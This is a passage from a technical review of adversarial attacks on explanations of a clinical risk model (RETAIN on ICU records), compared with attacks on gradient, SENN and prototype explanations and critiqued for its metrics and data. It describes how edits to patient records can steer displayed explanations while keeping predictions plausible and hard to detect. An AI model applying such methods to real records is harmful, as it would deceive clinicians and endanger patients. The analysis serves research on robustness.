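Under L2 or L∞, spreading the change over thirty values gives a much smaller penalty. Under L1, both edits have the same penalty, so the attacker gains nothing by spreading the change and does best to edit the few cells that most affect the explanation. If changing a cell improves the other goals by less than it adds to the penalty, the best edit leaves that cell unchanged.

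Spreading a change across an image makes sense because people don't notice a tiny shift in the colour of every pixel. But a doctor reads the individual values in a record, and many small changes can add up to a different clinical picture. Sun and colleagues give the example of an edit that adds diagnoses of both hypertension and heart failure to the record of a patient who had neither, which may amount to inventing a heart condition. They also preferred edits that change only a few cells because they wanted to find entries that clinicians should double-check.

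Razmi and colleagues give two reasons for using L1, both based on the data. Many cells are zero or filled in, so they carry little information and aren't worth editing. Some measurements also affect the output more than others, and L1 lets the search concentrate on the influential ones.

Rescaling makes the changes comparable as fractions of each column's range, but changes of the same size on this scale can differ in plausibility. A jump of 0.3 between one hour and the next could be plausible for heart rate, which rises with pain or agitation, but would be much less plausible for blood sodium, which normally changes slowly. The formula penalises both jumps equally and does not keep a value close to those in neighbouring hours.

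Sun and colleagues had already shown on the same kind of records that a few edits can change a prediction. They attacked an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, using a similar L1 penalty. For more than half the patients, they could change a prediction of survival to one of death by editing about 3% of the record, with no change larger than 0.15. In a table of 912 cells, that is about 27. When they allowed fewer edits, the changes had to be larger. The edits tended to fall in the most recent hours.

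These were conventional adversarial examples, so the numbers don't apply to interpretation attacks. An interpretation attack has to move hundreds of scores towards a target without changing the predicted class, which could take more or less editing.

### Restoring the class when it flips

The third term of the attack compares the logit of the original class with the largest logit of any other class. The term is zero while the original class has the higher logit, and otherwise equals the difference between the two. Logits work better here than probabilities because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes when the logits change, which leaves gradient descent with very small gradients.

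With fixed weights, the search can still accept a flipped class as the price of a better match to the target. The correction that Razmi and colleagues added is a balancing procedure, which they call a dynamic penalty:

1. Start with $\lambda_{exp}$ and $\lambda_{pred}$ both at 1, and run the search from the current version of the record.
2. If the class is unchanged, run the search again with the same weights.
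3. If the class has flipped, halve $\lambda_{exp}$, double $\lambda_{pred}$ and run the search again. Repeat until the original class returns, or give up if $\lambda_{pred}$ passes a preset limit.
4. Once the class has returned, run 10 extra steps with the adjusted weights to move the record away from the boundary. Then reset both weights to 1 and continue.

The attacker repeats the cycle up to 1,000 times, then chooses the version whose explanation is closest to the target from among those that kept the original class.

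Each adjustment multiplies the importance of the class, relative to the explanation, by 4. After five adjustments, $\lambda_{exp}$ is 1/32 and $\lambda_{pred}$ is 32, so the class counts 1,024 times as much relative to the explanation as it did at the start. The weight on the size of the edits stays fixed, so as $\lambda_{exp}$ shrinks, the size term gains influence over the explanation term and pulls the record back towards the original. A suitable edit may exist even if the procedure fails to find one, because gradient descent follows only one path from each starting point.

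### Why the edited records end up near the boundary

Razmi and colleagues observed that repeatedly applying and removing the penalty left the edited records near the decision boundary, where the two classes have equal logits. The predicted class stayed the same, but the model's confidence often changed. For the invented patient, an edited record with a logit of 0.02 would count as a success, although her displayed risk would have fallen from 69% to just over 50%. A doctor who had seen the earlier figure might notice the drop, and a detector that checks whether the logits look normal for the record might flag it.

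The third (class) term contributes to this drift because it is zero everywhere on the correct side of the boundary, whether the logit is 0.02 or 2. If the target belongs to the other class, the explanation term can push the record towards the boundary, and the class term does not counteract this until the record has crossed it.

The 10 extra steps are of limited help. Once the class has returned, the third term is zero again, so even a large $\lambda_{pred}$ has no effect. In the basic attack, only the term for the size of the edits reliably pulls the record back during those steps. If the attacker sets $\lambda_{size}$ to zero, as Razmi and colleagues did in some runs, nothing in the formula pushes the record away from the boundary.

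The procedure selects the final record from the successful versions only by how close each version's explanation is to the target. When the target lies on the other side of the boundary, the selected record will often be one that has almost crossed it.

### Two other ways to protect the prediction

To keep the logits closer to their original values, Razmi and colleagues tried two replacements for the third term. The first uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a model with two classes, if the original risk is $p$ and the edited risk is $q$, the divergence is

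$$
p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}
$$

The KL divergence between the predicted risks for the original and edited records is zero when the risks are equal and grows as they move apart in either direction. The "KL attack" therefore penalises a drift towards the decision boundary well before the predicted class changes.

The second replacement is a confidence margin. In the basic attack, the class penalty stops falling as soon as the original class is ahead. In the "Confident attack", it keeps falling until the original class leads by a chosen amount $\kappa$:

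$$
\max\Big(\max_{i\neq c^*} z_i(\tilde X)-z_{c^*}(\tilde X),\ -\kappa\Big)
$$

Razmi and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.8 because this value made the attack hard to detect. With two classes, a lead of 0.8 gives the predicted class a probability of about 69%.

The invented patient's original risk is also about 69%. The next table lists the three versions of the class term, before multiplying by $\lambda_{pred}$, for four possible edited records. Lower values are better for the attacker.

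| Logit after the edit | Risk | Basic term | KL term | Margin term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 82% | 0 | 0.05 | -0.80 |
| 0.78 (unchanged) | 69% | 0 | 0 | -0.78 |
| 0.10 | 52% | 0 | 0.05 | -0.10 |
| -0.30 (class flipped) | 43% | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The basic term doesn't distinguish between the first three records. The KL term is lowest for the unchanged prediction and is about as high for a rise to 82% as for a fall to 52%. The margin term penalises the fall to 52% but not the rise to 82%.

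Of the three, only the KL term directly penalizes departures from the original probability, but it does little to prevent a class flip for patients who start near the boundary. If a patient's logit moves from 0.05 to -0.05, the class flips although the predicted risk has changed by only 2.5 percentage points. The KL term is only about 0.001 in this case, so whether the class is preserved depends almost entirely on the balancing procedure.

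The margin term pushes borderline patients away from the decision boundary, but it can make the model more confident than it was about the original record. It also lets very confident predictions weaken. A patient's predicted risk could fall from 95% to 69% before the term had any effect. Razmi and colleagues reason that the model usually classifies clean records with high confidence, so a confident prediction should resemble the original one. This may hold for many patients, but the margin guarantees only a minimum level of confidence.

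Neither replacement accounts for a hospital's own decision threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20% and a patient's original predicted risk is 10%. The Confident attack with $\kappa = 0.8$ could let her predicted risk rise to 31% without penalty, because the model would still predict survival with the required margin, but she would now trigger an alert. An attacker who knew the threshold could measure the margin from a logit of -1.39 instead of 0, but Razmi and colleagues did not test this version.

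## How this differs from attacks on gradient explanations

Most earlier interpretation attacks targeted gradient explanations of image models. A separate procedure computes those explanations from a trained model, whereas RETAIN's contribution scores are terms in the calculation of its prediction. This difference changes the mathematics of the attack and the meaning of the result.

### Gradient explanations and the attacks on them

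The simplest gradient explanation lists the derivatives $\partial g/\partial x_i$, where $g$ is the logit of the predicted class and $x_i$ is the value of one pixel. Software usually displays the derivatives as a saliency map, a picture in which the pixels to which $g$ is most sensitive are brightest. Two common variants also use the pixel values. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by its pixel's value. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline such as a black image, averages each derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the image, and multiplies the average by the pixel's value minus its baseline value.

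Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, edited 512 photographs from ImageNet. They limited how much each pixel could change and took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most altered the explanation. They then kept the version with the most altered explanation among those the model still gave the original label. In one case the model still recognised a trailer truck, but the saliency map now highlighted a cloud above it. Random changes of the same size also reduced the overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after to less than 30% on average, although the deliberate changes altered the explanations far more.

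Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose the new explanation. They edited a picture of a dog, for example, until its explanation closely matched that of a picture of a cat. They attacked six explanation methods, using 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the model's outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. Their attack minimises

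$$
\lVert h(\tilde X)-h^\dagger\rVert^2+\lambda_{pred}\,\lVert g(\tilde X)-g(X)\rVert^2
$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $h^\dagger$ is the target, and $g$ here stands for all of the model's outputs. Razmi and colleagues use a similar first term but add a penalty for the size of the edit. The second term differs more. Dombrowski and colleagues penalise every change in the outputs, whereas the basic attack on RETAIN has no penalty until the class flips.

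### First and second derivatives

Both attacks need to know how the explanation responds to a small edit. A gradient explanation is already a derivative, so its rate of change is a second derivative:

$$
\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}=\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}
$$

The table of all these second derivatives is the Hessian, $H$. For a small edit $\Delta x$, the explanation changes by approximately $H\Delta x$, as Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*. If the Hessian is zero, gradient descent has no direction to follow.

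This is a problem for attackers because many image models use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Its graph consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. A whole network of such functions is also made of flat pieces. A small network with two inputs shows the difficulty:

$$
g(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)
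$$

The output of this network is always the larger of its two inputs.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Gradient explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | (1, 0) |
| Edited | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | (0, 1) |

Changing each input by 0.01 reverses the explanation and leaves the output the same. But gradient descent would never find this edit, because an edit of 0.001 at the original point has no effect on the explanation and so gives no indication that an edit of 0.01 would reverse it.

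Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues solved the problem in the same way. While searching for the edit, they replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of almost the same shape:

$$
\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)
$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the curve bends and has nothing to do with attention here. With $\beta=100$, the small network's explanation at the original point becomes (0.73, 0.27). Reducing the difference between the inputs by 0.001 now moves about 0.02 of the explanation from $x_1$ to $x_2$, so the attacker can tell which way to change the inputs. After the search, both groups tested the edited images on the original ReLU network, and the attacks still worked.

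An attack on RETAIN needs no such substitute. A contribution score is a product of attention weights, learned parameters and a recorded value, all of which the model uses to compute its prediction. The score's rate of change therefore contains only first derivatives of the attention weights, as in the formula for $\partial\omega_{l,m}/\partial x_{j,k}$ above. These derivatives would generally not be zero even if the attention networks used ReLU. The attention networks in the attacked model use softmax, tanh and similarly smooth functions, so an attack on a gradient explanation of RETAIN would not need softplus either.

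Gradient × input is closer to RETAIN's scores, because it also multiplies a coefficient by a value. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives vanish, so the attacker can see only how editing a pixel changes that pixel's own score. Similarly, if RETAIN's attention weights are frozen, editing a cell changes only that cell's score. If the weights can change, the edit also affects other cells' scores, and first derivatives measure that effect.

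First derivatives also take less computation than second derivatives. Tang and colleagues avoid second derivatives in their training method because of the computation they would require for every training example. The extra computation matters much less for an attacker with a single record, so the advantage is mostly convenience.

Razmi and colleagues at one point call their attack "gradient-free", but they also state that they run it by gradient descent. The term makes sense only if it refers to RETAIN's explanation, which uses no gradients. Readers could easily misread it, because in optimisation it usually means a search that uses only a model's outputs, and such a search could work without access to the model's parameters.

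Attacks on image explanations benefit from the large number of inputs, while the attack on RETAIN does not. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of image explanations to this number. In the simplest case, a model applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the weight vector has Euclidean length 1 and an attacker changes each of $d$ inputs by $\epsilon$, the sum can change by up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is nearly 390 for a photograph with about 150,000 numbers, but only about 30 for a record with 912. Extra inputs give an attacker no such benefit when the limit is on the total size of the edits, as under the L1 norm.

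### Does joint production make the attack harder?

Razmi and colleagues argue that RETAIN is harder to attack because it produces its prediction and explanation together, so changing the explanation can easily change the clinical picture the model uses and therefore the predicted class. The sum rule supports this argument, because one score can't fall unless other scores rise or the logit falls. A plain gradient explanation has no such link to the output, since adding 10 to a model's logit would leave every derivative the same. Razmi and colleagues observed class flips in RETAIN, which show that the link has practical effects.

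However, the sum rule is a single condition on 912 scores, and it isn't special to built-in explanations. Integrated gradients obeys one too. Write $\bar x$ for the baseline. Along the line from $\bar x$ to $x$, the chain rule turns the sum of the scores into the total change in the output:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_i h_i &=\int_0^1\sum_i (x_i-\bar x_i)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\big)\,dt\\
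&=\int_0^1\frac{d}{dt}\,g\big(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\big)\,dt\\
&=g(x)-g(\bar x)
\end{aligned}
$$

The baseline's output has the same role as RETAIN's bias. An attacker who keeps the model's output constant must therefore keep the sum of the scores constant in both cases.

The condition gives little protection in the small ReLU network. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns scores of (0.51, 0) to the original input and (0, 0.51) to the edited input. Both pairs add up to 0.51, but the entire score has moved from the first feature to the second.

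The experiments don't show much benefit either. Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest of their three main methods to attack. But they removed the signs of the scores and rescaled them to a fixed total before measuring the change, so their results are weak evidence about a rule for signed scores. Dombrowski and colleagues also made integrated gradients produce their target explanations. SHAP scores also add up to a fixed total, yet SHAP was unstable in the 2018 tests by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola.

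A built-in explanation can even be less stable than a gradient explanation of the same model. Suppose a model's logit is exactly $x_1+x_2$, but the model computes it with coefficients that depend on the input:

$$
\theta_1=1+c(x)\,x_2,\qquad \theta_2=1-c(x)\,x_1
$$

The contribution scores $\theta_1x_1$ and $\theta_2x_2$ sum to $x_1+x_2$ for any function $c(x)$, because the terms containing $c(x)$ cancel. If both inputs are 0.5 and $c$ is 2, the scores are 1 and 0. If a tiny edit to the inputs switches $c$ to -2, the scores become approximately 0 and 1, while the logit barely changes. The gradient explanation of this model is (1, 1) for every input, so no edit can change it.

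Nothing in RETAIN's training discourages this sort of hidden exchange between scores. How much of it occurs in a trained model is an open question and probably depends on the data.

The class flips are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the basic attack on RETAIN does not penalise changes in the logit until the class has changed. Dombrowski and colleagues penalised every change in the outputs from the start, and their outputs barely changed. Some of Razmi and colleagues' difficulty may therefore come from their choice of penalty. A fair test would attack RETAIN's own scores and integrated gradients on the same model, with the same patients and penalties, and count the flips in each case. No such comparison is known. On present evidence, producing the explanation and prediction together adds a real but weak constraint.

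### Self-explaining models for images

RETAIN belongs to a wider family of models that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) describe in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. In its simplest form, such a model computes

$$
f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)
$$

where each $h_i(x)$ is a feature that people can understand and $\theta_i(x)$ is its coefficient for this particular input. RETAIN fits the formula apart from its bias. Its features are the recorded measurements themselves, and the coefficient of measurement $k$ at visit $j$ is $\alpha_jW(\beta_j\odot W_{emb}[:,k])$.

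Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that if the coefficients can vary without limit, the model is no easier to interpret than any other deep network, so they train their own model, the self-explaining neural network (SENN), with an extra penalty. When the features are the raw inputs, the penalty is the size of the difference between the model's gradient and its coefficients, $\lVert\nabla_xf(x)-\theta(x)\rVert$. For RETAIN, that difference consists of exactly the two attention terms that the contribution scores leave out, and RETAIN is trained without a penalty on it.

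Even a zero penalty would not rule out an attack. The small ReLU network fits the same formula if we use its gradient, (1, 0) or (0, 1), as its coefficients. The difference is then zero except where the two inputs are equal, but changing each input by 0.01 still reverses the explanation.

Zheng and colleagues attacked a SENN that described handwritten digits using 12 learned concepts, and they let every pixel change by up to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for these images, that is nearly a third of the range. The same limit in a health record would let an attacker change all 912 values by up to 0.3, whereas the attack on RETAIN aims to make only a few edits.

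Within this limit, the attack moved the concepts a long way. Across the whole test set, Zheng and colleagues measured the distance from each attacked image's concepts to those of the closest match among 100 randomly chosen targets showing other digits. This distance was generally smaller than the distance from an original image's concepts to those of the nearest image of the same digit. For example, the concepts of an attacked 9 could be closer to those of some 2 than an ordinary 9's concepts are to those of any other 9.

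The SENN coefficients hardly changed, although Zheng and colleagues had expected them to respond as if the model had received a picture of the target digit. They left open why this happened. SENN's design doesn't fully explain it, because the design limits changes in the coefficients only relative to changes in the concepts, so the coefficients may still change a lot when the concepts do.

They used the same pixel limit to attack PrototypeDL, the model with constant weights, which in this experiment compared each image with 15 stored digits. The attack increased the distances between the picture of a 2 and the two stored 2s from 0.23 and 0.34 to 1.29 and 1.12, leaving the picture nearest to a stored 0, at a distance of 0.94. Before the attack, nearly every test image was closer to the stored examples of its own digit than to those of any other. Afterwards, the distances to the same digit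 and to other digits were almost indistinguishable.

PrototypeDL is a hard case for the claim that joint production protects an explanation, because it computes its answer from the displayed distances alone.

| Model | Features | Coefficients | What the attack mainly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | Learned concepts | Vary with the input, trained to be stable | Concepts |
| PrototypeDL | Distances to stored digits | Constant | Distances |
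| RETAIN | Recorded measurements | Vary with the input, no stability penalty | Coefficients |

Attacks on SENN and PrototypeDL exploit the features in the formula, whereas attacks on RETAIN mainly exploit the coefficients, which its attention networks compute internally. In SENN and PrototypeDL, a neural network computes the features from the pixels, and an attacker can make it compute misleading ones. A viewer can see that the picture is still a 9 but can't check a concept's value by eye. In RETAIN, a heart rate in the explanation is the heart rate in the record, so an attacker can change it only by falsifying the measurement.

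### Accurate explanations of altered reasoning

The scores in the invented patient's edited record are the amounts the model added to reach its logit, so the new explanation accurately describes the new calculation. To lower the displayed score for heart rate by 0.54, the attacker had to make the model add 0.54 less for heart rate.

A gradient explanation can change without any comparable change in the calculation. In the small ReLU network, the edit changed no input or intermediate result by more than 0.02, and the output stayed at 0.51, but all of the attribution moved from $x_1$ to $x_2$. A user who took the explanation as an account of where the output came from would believe that the network now calculated the output in a completely different way.

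Ghorbani and colleagues object to calling such an explanation wrong. A saliency map correctly measures how sensitive the model is to small changes at one particular input, both before and after the edit. They instead fault the network because its sensitivity changes so abruptly. They are right about what the map measures, since raising $x_1$ by 0.001 at the edited point would have no effect on the output. The error is reading a sensitivity as a contribution, which is easy to do when software presents the map as the reason for a prediction.

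It's also unclear how often the calculation in a large network stays almost the same when the saliency map is manipulated. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the outputs were nearly constant, but quite different activity in the hidden layers can produce similar outputs. The small network proves only that a saliency map can change while the calculation barely does.

RETAIN's scores also have a limit. They accurately show how much each measurement contributed to the model's output, but not that the hypothetical patient's heart rate received less weight because someone edited her creatinine value.

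The two kinds of attack would need different repairs. When only the explanation method is fragile, computing the explanation differently may recover approximately the original map from the same altered image, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with a smoothed version of the network. With RETAIN, an exact breakdown of the model's sum for the edited record would still show the new reasons, because the model used them. Recovering the old reasons would require changing the record or the model.

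### Recent attacks on interpretable models

*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attacks that edit the input from attacks that change the model. Work on interpretable models since 2025 includes both kinds of attack, but nearly all of it concerns images.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) attacked by changing the model. Their targets were networks that explain a prediction by matching parts of an image to stored examples, much as PrototypeDL does with whole digits. In one experiment, they replaced a bird classifier's stored examples with parts of car photographs. The classifier still identified bird species with 85% accuracy, but its explanations now showed similarities to cars. The network computes similarity from its internal numbers, and the result need not match what a person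 sees.

They also planted backdoors in a model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned during training, that makes a model respond to a particular mark in the image. Here, the mark changed the prediction from benign to malignant. In one version the explanation stayed the same, and in another it was replaced by a misleading one that drew attention away from the mark. Both versions require the attacker to influence the training process or data.

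In 2019, Zheng and colleagues attacked two models with built-in explanations. Baniecki and Biecek nevertheless credit a 2021 attack by Hoffmann and colleagues as the first to question the safety of such models.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) studies concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features, such as a curved beak, and then use only those features to choose a class. Sridhar's attack changes the features to change the class, so it is a conventional adversarial example that works through the explanation. The experiments covered 15 bird species and 312 features.

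Sridhar also proposes a training method and reports that, with little loss of accuracy, the smallest change in the features that flips a prediction rises from 0.46 to over 4,200. The second figure is hard to believe, because each feature lies between 0 and 1, so no two sets of 312 features can be more than about 17.7 apart. If flipping a prediction took a change of 4,200, the classifier would have to give every bird the same label.

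*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) is the one direct test of a related question, whether a built-in explanation protects the prediction. It examines the idea that networks with stored image parts might resist conventional attacks because an attacker would also have to manipulate the explanation. The experiments used ballot images and an attacker without access to the model's parameters. The interpretable model was as vulnerable as ordinary ones when judged by accuracy alone. The attacks targeted only the prediction, so a person who also inspected the explanations might still have noticed something odd.

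## Measuring the change, and the results on intensive-care records

A conventional adversarial example either changes the predicted class or doesn't, so researchers report the percentage of records for which it works. An interpretation attack changes hundreds of contribution scores by different amounts, and there is no natural threshold for counting the explanation as changed. If an attack counted as a success when none of the five largest original scores remained among the five largest, for example, the success rate would depend heavily on the choice of five.

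Razmi and colleagues instead measured how much the explanations changed. Their procedure fails for a patient when it can't restore the original class, but they don't report how often that happened.

### Signed top-K overlap

Ghorbani and colleagues compared image explanations by counting how many of the most important pixels stayed the same. The signed top-K overlap adapts this idea to health records. It lists the $K$ cells with the largest scores in each explanation, ignoring signs, and counts the cells that are on both lists and have the same sign in both:

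$$
\mathrm{topK}(\tilde\omega,\omega)=\big|\{c\in A\cap B:\ \tilde\omega_c\,\omega_c>0\}\big|
$$

Here $A$ is the list for the edited record and $B$ the list for the original. The sign matters because a drug whose score changes from -0.5 to +0.5 would stay on both lists, although it now raises the predicted risk of death instead of lowering it. With two classes, the sign has a fixed meaning only if the scores describe the difference between "dies" and "survives", but the paper doesn't specify which scores it uses.

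The invented patient from earlier has four scores. The table also includes the target explanation from the example of the attack formula.

| Contribution score | Original | Edited | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, visit 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Creatinine, visit 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Heart rate, visit 2 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Creatinine, visit 2 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

For the same edit, the overlap between the original and edited explanations depends on $K$. It is 0 with $K=1$, because the largest score moves from heart rate to creatinine, but complete with $K=2$, because both lists contain the same two cells.

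The measure also treats neighbouring hours as unrelated. If the largest score moves from heart rate at hour 47 to heart rate at hour 48, the overlap falls, even though a doctor would still read "recent heart rate" as the main reason.

### The time-weighted overlap

Razmi and colleagues argue that doctors compare measurements taken at the same time and care more about some hours than others. Their second measure, which they call "asymmetrical", finds the signed top-K overlap separately for each hour, multiplies it by a weight $\varphi_j$ for that hour, and adds up the results:

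$$
\sum_{j=1}^{48}\varphi_j\,\mathrm{topK}(\tilde\omega_j,\omega_j)
$$

Suppose a record has three hours with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and $K$ is 1. If the top measurement stays the same in the first two hours and changes in the third, the result is 0.4. If it stays the same only in the third hour, the result is 0.6.

The weights can come from medical knowledge or from the model. To get them from the model, Razmi and colleagues suggest taking 100 random clean records, adding up all the scores at each hour, and averaging the totals over the records. They don't mention taking absolute values first, which would prevent negative weights. Without that step, an hour's weight could be negative, because the scores at one hour add up to that hour's contribution to the logit, which can be negative. Keeping the same top measurement in that hour would then lower the overlap.

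A more serious weakness is that the time-weighted overlap responds only to changes among the scores within a single hour. In the contribution formula, the visit-level attention $\alpha_j$ is positive and multiplies all 19 scores at hour $j$, so changing it alters neither their order nor their signs. If an edit moved nearly all the visit-level attention from hour 48 to hour 20 and left the variable-level attention alone, the doctor would see a very different explanation, but the overlap would still be complete because the weights $\varphi_j$ don't change with the record.

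### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest amount of work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work means the amount moved times the distance it moves. Razmi and colleagues calculate it between the original and edited scores of each measurement and add up the 19 distances:

$$
\sum_{k=1}^{19}W_1\big(\tilde\omega_{\cdot,k},\ \omega_{\cdot,k}\big)
$$

They chose this distance because they consider it well suited to changes in time series, but their formula can be read in two ways, one of which ignores time.

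SciPy's *wasserstein_distance*, a function in a widely used Python library, accepts both. If a user supplies only the 48 scores, the function treats them as a bag of values with equal weight. The distance is then the average gap between the two lists after sorting each by size. If the user supplies the hours as positions and the scores as weights, the function treats the scores as mass spread over time, rescales each total to 1, and measures how far the mass has to move. The readings give very different answers for a measurement with three hourly scores:

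| Change in the scores | As a bag of values | As mass moved through time |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.17 | 0 |

Under the first reading, the distance misses a shift in importance from the last hour to the first, and under the second it misses a halving of the measurement's importance. Razmi and colleagues justify their choice by describing the distance as the cost of moving mass and the scores as a time series, which fits the second reading. But their formula contains only the scores, not the hours, which fits the first. The second reading would also need a rule for negative scores, because an hour can't hold negative mass. The paper gives no such rule and doesn't specify which reading the experiments used.

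For the invented patient, the bag-of-values reading gives 0.27 for heart rate and 0.27 for creatinine, or 0.54 in total. This version detects that creatinine has replaced heart rate because the sizes of both measurements' scores have changed. It would miss a change only if an edit moved a measurement's scores between hours without changing their sizes.

### Closeness to the target

The attack tries to reach a target explanation, so moving away from the original isn't enough. Razmi and colleagues therefore divide each measure of the edited explanation against the target by the same measure against the original. For the signed top-K overlap, with $\omega^\dagger$ as the target, the ratio is

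$$
\frac{\mathrm{topK}(\tilde\omega,\omega^\dagger)}{\mathrm{topK}(\tilde\omega,\omega)}
$$

A ratio above 1 means the edited explanation shares more top cells with the target than with the original. The time-weighted ratio works the same way. For the Wasserstein distance, a ratio below 1 is better for the attacker, because a smaller distance to the target means a closer match.

With $K=1$, the invented patient's edited explanation has the same top cell as the target and a different one from the original. The ratio is 1 divided by 0, which is undefined even though the edit succeeded completely. With $K=2$, all three explanations share the same two top cells, so the ratio is 1. The Wasserstein ratio, using the bag-of-values reading, works better here. The edited explanation is 0.05 from the target and 0.54 from the original, so the ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.54, or 0.09.

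A top-K ratio is also hard to interpret without its value before the attack. The original explanation overlaps completely with itself, so the starting ratio is the number of top cells it already shares with the target, divided by $K$. If the attack then matches the target perfectly, the ratio becomes the reciprocal of that starting value. With $K=10$, the possibilities include:

| Top cells shared by the original and the target | Ratio before the attack | Ratio after a perfect match |
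|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined |

A perfect match with the target gives a ratio of 2 for one patient and 10 for another. A poor match can also give a ratio of 2. If an edited explanation shares two of its ten top cells with the target and one with the original, its ratio is 2, but at least seven of its top cells match neither.

An average of such ratios over patients can mostly reflect the few patients with very small overlaps. Razmi and colleagues don't explain how they averaged the ratios or handled an overlap of zero, and they don't give the ratios before the attack in the text. They also don't say whether the targets in the experiments were other patients' scores or class averages, which affects the starting ratio. Reporting the overlaps with the target and with the original separately, before and after the attack, would avoid most of these problems.

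The Wasserstein ratio avoids this problem for successful attacks, because a perfect match always gives 0. But it is undefined for an unedited record, whose distance from the original is zero, and it can be very large when an attack barely changes the explanation.

### The records and the model

MIMIC-III covers more than 45,000 patients who stayed in critical care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. Sun and colleagues prepared a version with 19 measurements, of which six are vital signs, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, and 13 are laboratory values, such as creatinine, sodium and lactate. Razmi and colleagues count 3,177 positive records, from patients who died, and 30,344 negative ones.

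These numbers don't match the original description of the data. Sun and colleagues report 37,559 records and 4,153 deaths, so the later version has about 4,000 fewer records and nearly 1,000 fewer deaths. The smaller counts had already appeared in *RADAR*, an earlier study from the same university by Wang, Tang and colleagues. *RADAR* tested a detector of conventional adversarial examples and described its data as taken directly from Sun and colleagues. Neither *RADAR* nor the study that followed it explains the difference.

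Razmi and colleagues trained RETAIN on 80% of the records and kept the rest, about 6,700, for testing. The model used gated recurrent units, a common type of recurrent network, with 128 hidden units in each of its two attention networks. On the test records, it had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC, called AUC earlier) of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.86.

The model's accuracy was 0.86, but always predicting survival would score about 0.91 on the full data, because 30,344 of the 33,521 patients survived. Accuracy is a poor guide when one outcome is so much more common. The model ranks patients well, with an AUROC of 0.92. Its AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, was 0.73, compared with about 0.09 for a random ranking. Precision is the share of predicted deaths that are correct, and recall is the share of actual deaths that the model predicts.

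The low accuracy comes from false alarms, as the model's F1 score of 0.57 makes clear. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number. If $t$ is the share of all patients whom the model correctly predicts to die, and $e$ is the share it gets wrong, then

$$
F_1=\frac{2t}{2t+e}
$$

An accuracy of 0.86 means that $e=0.14$, so $t$ is about 0.093. If deaths were as common among the test patients as in the full data, they made up about 0.095 of the total, and the model correctly predicted nearly all of them. It must then also have predicted death for survivors who made up about 14% of all test patients. Its precision is therefore about 0.40, so roughly three in five predictions of death were wrong.

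The next table compares this result with those of two LSTMs that other researchers trained on versions of the same data. RETAIN's precision and recall are calculated from the rounded scores. The sets of records and the test procedures differ somewhat.

| Model | AUROC | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN, Razmi and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.57 | about 0.40 | above 0.9 |
| LSTM, Sun and colleagues | 0.909 | 0.543 | 0.410 | 0.807 |
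| LSTM, Wang and colleagues | 0.812 | 0.603 | 0.536 | 0.702 |

RETAIN predicts about as well as the other models, so the attack's success wasn't merely due to the model failing to learn the task. Sun and colleagues trained their LSTM on equal numbers of deaths and survivals, which tends to make a model predict death too often. Razmi and colleagues may have done the same, but they don't describe how they handled the imbalance.

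The false alarms matter because the attack preserves whatever class the model predicted, right or wrong. Sun and colleagues attacked only patients whom their model had classified correctly. Razmi and colleagues don't say whether they did the same, how many patients they attacked in their main comparison, or how many of those were predicted to die. The mix of predictions could affect the results. Both earlier studies found that changing a prediction from death to survival took more editing than the reverse, so an interpretation attack may also be easier for some predictions than others.

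### What the attack achieved

Razmi and colleagues compared the basic attack, the KL attack and the Confident attack for several values of $\lambda_{size}$, the weight on the size of the edits. They chose the number of cycles and extra steps by grid search, trying a set of combinations and keeping the best.

A smaller $\lambda_{size}$ brought the explanations closer to their targets, as expected from the attack formula, in which a lower penalty allows larger edits. The caption of the main chart incorrectly describes a smaller $\lambda_{size}$ as producing smaller edits, which contradicts both the formula and the rest of the paper. Larger edits are also easier to detect, so an attacker who wants a closer match must accept a greater risk of discovery.

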